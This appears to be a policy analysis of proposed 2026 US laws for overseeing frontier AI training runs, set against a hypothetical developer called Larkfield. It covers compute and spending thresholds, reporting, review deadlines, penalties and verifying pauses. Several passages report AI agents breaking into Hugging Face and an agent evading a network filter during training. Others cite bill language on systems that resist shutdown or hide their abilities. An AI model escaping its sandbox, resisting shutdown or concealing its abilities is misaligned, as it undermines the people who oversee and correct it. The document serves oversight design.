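| Cost | More than $100 million of computing at market prices, in the AI Kill Switch Act | Yes at $4 per chip-hour, no at $3.50 | Wait for prices to fall |
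| Company size | More than $1 billion a year on AI research, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | No | Spread the spending among partners |
| Capability | Able to help design weapons or deceive people, in a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Unknown until somebody tests the model | Avoid testing |

**Operations.** The main argument for counting operations is that Larkfield can calculate the number before training starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases in which the calculation becomes a legal dispute. A run may crash and restart from a saved copy, which raises the question of whether the repeated work counts twice. A model may continue learning after release. A covered model may produce a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators can settle each case by statute, but states may settle them differently.

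Someone must also be able to change the threshold. The Sanders-Casar bill would let a new secretary adjust it every year, according to The Standard. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill, starts at $10^{26}$ and allows another definition only if Congress approves the Energy Secretary's rule (Congress Docket). Letting the secretary adjust it is faster, but would also allow a secretary who disliked the law to raise the threshold until nobody was covered.

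If a rule sets its threshold in dollars, the amount of computation needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper, so the rule keeps covering only the most expensive projects. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, gained a $100 million test for this reason. The drawback is that as prices drop, the rule stops covering models that are just as dangerous as those it covered the year before.

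Covering companies based on what their models can do comes closest to what legislators are worried about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Abilities are also hardest to measure during training, which is when a training rule would depend on the measurement.

The wording of a definition could also decide whether the law bans a future technology or an existing product. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while other accounts of the bill say "exceed" across most domains. A prosecutor using the first wording could argue that models on sale today are already covered, because they match people on a broad range of tasks.

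### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, who wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan have a second argument that does not depend on how anyone counts operations. Some of the worst failures at an AI company would have nothing to do with the properties of a particular model. They give these examples:

- A company guards a new training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds its own models.
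- It fails to vet its staff, and one of them sabotages the systems that keep its models safe.
- It quietly abolishes an internal safety committee.
- It owns a highly capable model that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker one that does. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the two together might be.

American law treats banks and drugs differently, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A drug maker's conduct doesn't make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, but a bank's mistakes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so many bank rules depend on the bank's size. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year, which would spare start-ups the paperwork. Legislators would seldom need to update that figure, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more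 slowly than their models do.

But Larkfield, with $600 million in research spending, could carry out a run above the American threshold, keep the model to itself and remain outside the law. Spending is also hard to define, because an accountant can treat chips as a purchase this year or spread their cost over five years, and a partner can pay for the data. A company trigger also identifies who may be doing dangerous work but not when a particular run begins, which a regulator needs to know to examine the run in time.

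The two approaches are easy to combine, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for it. The important drafting choice is whether to join the tests with "and" or "or". Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts summarise it, would cover only companies that train very large models *and* have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, which leaves Larkfield out. A law that applied to any company that spends $1 billion *or* starts a run above $10^{26}$ operations would cover both Larkfield and a large company that makes progress through many smaller runs. Larkfield could have lighter duties, such as registering, keeping logs and admitting inspectors, while the largest companies would also publish safety plans and pay for audits.

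Small differences in wording can change which models a rule covers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a single system, a model released in March would be outside the law until the following January at the earliest, and many developers would have replaced it by then. The Homeland Security Secretary could fix this in the yearly update of definitions that the bill requires.

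### Who reports, and what a report can prove

Developers know the most about their own training runs and have the most reason to understate them. Cloud providers and chip sellers know less, but they can supply figures independently of the developer.

Suppose Larkfield rents its chips and declares $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is below the threshold. Its invoices show 27.9 million chip-hours, enough for $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations at peak speed, so the declared figure implies that the chips ran at 32% of peak. Some training runs are that slow, so the invoices cannot prove that Larkfield lied. If it had declared $10^{25}$, the implied speed would be 4% of peak, and an official would have good reason to visit.

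A drafter can remove most of this dispute by basing the threshold on capacity. The duty would apply once a project had reserved enough chip-hours to perform $10^{26}$ operations at peak speed, even if crashes, restarts or slow software reduced the actual total. Some projects would therefore be covered without reaching $10^{26}$ operations, which is tolerable if they only have to file a notice but unfair if they need a permit.

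Staff are the other source. At a company that owns its site, they may be the only people who could report a hidden run, so the rule should protect staff who report one and let them go directly to the regulator.

### Notice, permission and silence

The argument for requiring a permit rather than just a notice is that some harms cannot be undone, and a company in a race will take risks that fall on everyone else. The argument against it is that the model does not exist before training, so officials could judge the company's security, monitoring and testing plan, but not what the model would be able to do.

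Drug trials offer a middle course, in which the company can start if the regulator doesn't object within 30 days. If 12,900 rented chips stood idle for 30 days, Larkfield would lose about $37 million, a third of the cost of the run. It could avoid that loss by filing when it ordered the chips. Orders this large take months to arrive, so the regulator could finish its review before the first rack was installed.

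Every deadline needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it, and current bills make different choices:

- In the American AI Security Act, silence favours the developer, which may release its model when the review period ends.
- In the AI Kill Switch Act, silence favours the government. A company may ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the answer is no. The company must obey in the meantime, though it can go to a federal appeals court.
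- In the Sanders-Casar bill, the ban on training continues until a new department is ready.

Whether a regulator's silence should count as approval depends on whether the step can be undone. A regulator can stop a training run partway through, so silence before the start can safely count as approval, as long as officials keep the power to intervene later. Nobody can take back published weights, so silence on a request to publish them should count as refusal. An emergency order should expire after a few weeks unless an official renews it with reasons, because otherwise a government with no evidence could keep it in force by not replying.

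### What to withhold after a breach

Fines are the default lever. The Kill Switch Act has the largest of the federal bills discussed here, up to $20 million a day while a company defies an order, or $7.3 billion a year. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about twice that in February 2026, so a company might prefer to pay the fine if its main product were at stake. The bill also lets the Attorney General go to court, and a company would find it harder to treat a judge's order as a business expense.

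The Sanders-Casar bill has the harshest penalty, which its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. No gain from breaking the rule could outweigh that. But prosecutors would probably hesitate to ask a court to close a company with thousands of staff and perhaps hundreds of millions of users, and a developer that expects this will discount the threat.

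A penalty is easier to scale to the breach when it withholds something the company still needs. A developer that submits false records could lose the right to have its model considered for release until it corrects them. One that turns inspectors away could lose its licence to operate the site. The rule could also bar chip sellers and cloud providers from supplying a developer that hides a training run. This ban works even against a company that owns its data centre and sells nothing. If chips double in speed every two years, a developer that cannot buy new ones for four years will have hardware a quarter as fast as its rivals' newest chips.

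The rule should also penalize individuals. A large run needs skilled staff, and they gain much less than the company does from breaking the law. If an engineer would earn an extra $1 million by helping to conceal a run and sees a 20% chance of being caught, a penalty equivalent to losing more than $5 million would be enough to deter them. The Sanders-Casar bill would imprison some offenders for up to 20 years and bar others from the AI industry for ten, according to The Standard. For a well-paid specialist, the ten-year bar alone might be equivalent to losing $5 million. It would also give the engineer a good reason to refuse a manager who asked for help.

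### Three proposals against the five questions

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any "advanced" system, generally one that took at least $10^{25}$ operations to train. According to The Standard, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet released. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

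This is the only proposal that would stop a training run before anything had gone wrong, but it is also the hardest to police. A new run of $10^{25}$ operations needs 1,300 Blackwells for 90 days, which many buildings could hold. Fine-tuning needs far less. Adjusting a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which a single server with eight H100s could do in a little over two days. Anyone who has downloaded a large open model could therefore break the law in an office. Read literally, the ban on modification would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, so the text needs an exception for repairs.

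The length of the pause would depend on how fast the government hired. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003, about two months after Congress created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies. A department for AI would have to recruit most of its experts from the companies it was regulating, under a president who opposes its purpose.

Two proposals are called the SAFE AI Act. Crowell & Moring describes Senator Mark Warner's as a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, together with a ban on software made to bypass AI safety controls. The House outline by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer is still unfinished, and its most important part is the response to a bad evaluation. If evaluators can only write a report, the developer is free to continue. They would have a lever if the final bill let the government respond by limiting the inputs to further development,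 such as new chips or rented capacity.

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would both let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop certain activities. The FRONTIER Act's order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment. The Kill Switch Act lists orders to stop a system from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. It does not list an order to stop training, although its wording would allow a government lawyer to argue that a "proportionate" order could include one.

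The two bills also require different evidence. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to find that a catastrophe is imminent, while the Kill Switch Act requires the Homeland Security Secretary to find that an incident has happened. Incidents include a system resisting shutdown or hiding its abilities, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The developer would usually supply the evidence, within 15 days of learning of the incident.

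The Kill Switch Act has the better procedure once an order exists. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data and confirm that it has obeyed, and the government must then verify this by audit, remote data or inspection. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question whether the bill would cover another Hugging Face breach. The bill exempts tests, but it defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. Even then, the bill would apply only to systems offered to others.

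| Question | Sanders-Casar pause | SAFE AI Act, House outline | FRONTIER Act order | Kill Switch Act order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the research need the thing? | It needs legal permission, but the chips work without it | No, evaluators examine the work and supply nothing | It needs legal permission, once an order exists | No, the order mainly stops service |
| Do few hands hold it? | One department | Depends on who may evaluate | One secretary | One secretary |
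| Can a breach be seen? | Large new runs perhaps, fine-tuning hardly ever | Yes, if evaluators work inside | Only if auditors or staff report it | Yes for public services, and officials must check |
| Can the holder refuse, and will it? | The pause needs no decision, later approvals do | In an emergency | Only after finding an imminent catastrophe | Only after an incident |
| Can the researcher find a substitute? | Training abroad, or smaller models that reason for longer | A friendlier evaluator, if companies choose | Work on models outside the order | Internal use, or open weights |

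None of the proposals answers the first question well, because they are directed only at the developer. A stop order would be much harder to defy if the government also sent it to the cloud provider, which would have to switch off the chips.

Coverage is a further weakness. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, describes the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. Its main duties applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that had trained a frontier model, so Larkfield would have been exempt. The draft handled visibility well for the companies it covered. Licensed auditors would have come every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Those duties would have expired after three years unless Congress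 renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit an ageing threshold, but it also lets developers wait for the duties to lapse.

Anthropic's draft is even more cautious, leaving the decision to a federal judge. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

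### Could anyone confirm the 2026 pauses?

Developers have sometimes promised to stop training if it became unsafe. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes such promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and says none of the companies took "meaningful steps" to back them up. Anthropic had already weakened its promise in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported.

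The rest of the charge is too strong, because two of the three companies had stopped some training that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

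On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

The pauses show that a company can stop a large training project partway through and restart it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, so a pause delays the project but loses little finished work. Two idle weeks would cost Larkfield about $17 million, or less if it used the chips for other work. The pauses also weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, since OpenAI held back its largest run while its rivals carried on. But they are poor evidence that a company would obey an order, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop, when to stop it and when to resume.

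Nobody outside the companies could have confirmed the August and September pauses from chip and electricity use. OpenAI's cloud providers would have noticed if thousands of chips had fallen idle, but a company that pauses one project normally gives the chips to another. Reinforcement learning also looks much like ordinary use of a model. No provider could have told "deployment-focused" training from other training, or the "most capable models" from the rest. METR investigated OpenAI that August, but its report was about what the agents had done at Hugging Face, so the public had only the companies' word that they had paused.

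The situation improved in November, when METR began examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run from inside. Its staff could confirm that this run had stopped, as long as OpenAI kept giving them access, but they could not rule out similar work elsewhere in the company.

A law could make a pause easier to check by requiring the developer to give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the model on the day of the order. The fingerprint is a short code computed from all the model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the code. When the pause ended, an inspector would compute the code again, and a match would show that nobody had trained that copy. The developer could have trained another copy, so it would also have to account for its chip-hours during the pause. With 12,900 chips, Larkfield would have to account for about 310,000 chip-hours a day, and a hidden run of significant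 size would leave either a large gap in the records or a false entry that an inspector could test.

### The case against a training rule

President Trump opposes nearly all of this. His June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licence before release, and in September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders-Casar bill as unlikely to pass, even though some current employees of AI companies endorsed it.

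Trump has also asked when the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, because large developers can afford compliance staff and a permit system could protect them from companies like Larkfield. Ball and Ramakrishnan share the worry about start-ups, which is part of their case for a high spending threshold. The "or" trigger does put start-ups at a disadvantage, which the drafter can reduce by keeping a newcomer's duties light but cannot remove.

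Trump's most frequent objection is competition with China, which is a strong argument against a long pause. If the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington approved for Chinese companies were delivered, they could carry out about 110 runs of Larkfield's size during a one-year American pause. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. His bill would tell the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would take effect without waiting for one.

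The objection is much weaker against a duty to register chips and file a notice, because a developer that files when it orders its chips loses no time. But a registry of every large training project in the country would be an obvious target for foreign spies, so it should hold only quantities, dates and fingerprints, and training methods should stay on the company's premises.

Refusing to license also does not prevent the government from intervening, as the June export directive against Anthropic's models showed. A developer might reasonably prefer a statute with a test, a deadline and a right of appeal.

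Voters seem less opposed to AI regulation than the president. Hendrix cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Early signs that a rule is failing

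A training rule could fail quietly for years, because the work it covers is out of sight. Officials could watch for these signs:

- Declared runs bunch just under the threshold. Several at $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and none at $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ would suggest that developers are designing around the number.
- Registered chips pile up faster than declared work. If a company's chips double and its reported chip-hours stay flat, either the chips are idle or the reports are wrong.
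- Victims discover incidents before developers report them. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.
- Models below the threshold start to pass tests for dangerous abilities that only covered models passed a year earlier.
- The regulator lets most review periods run out without sending a question, so that silence makes the decisions.
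- The gap between the end of training and release grows, which would mean that companies are using their best models privately for longer.
- Large developers move from rented chips to their own sites soon after cloud providers get a duty to report.
- Evaluators accept more redactions, interview fewer engineers, or leave to work for the companies they were examining.
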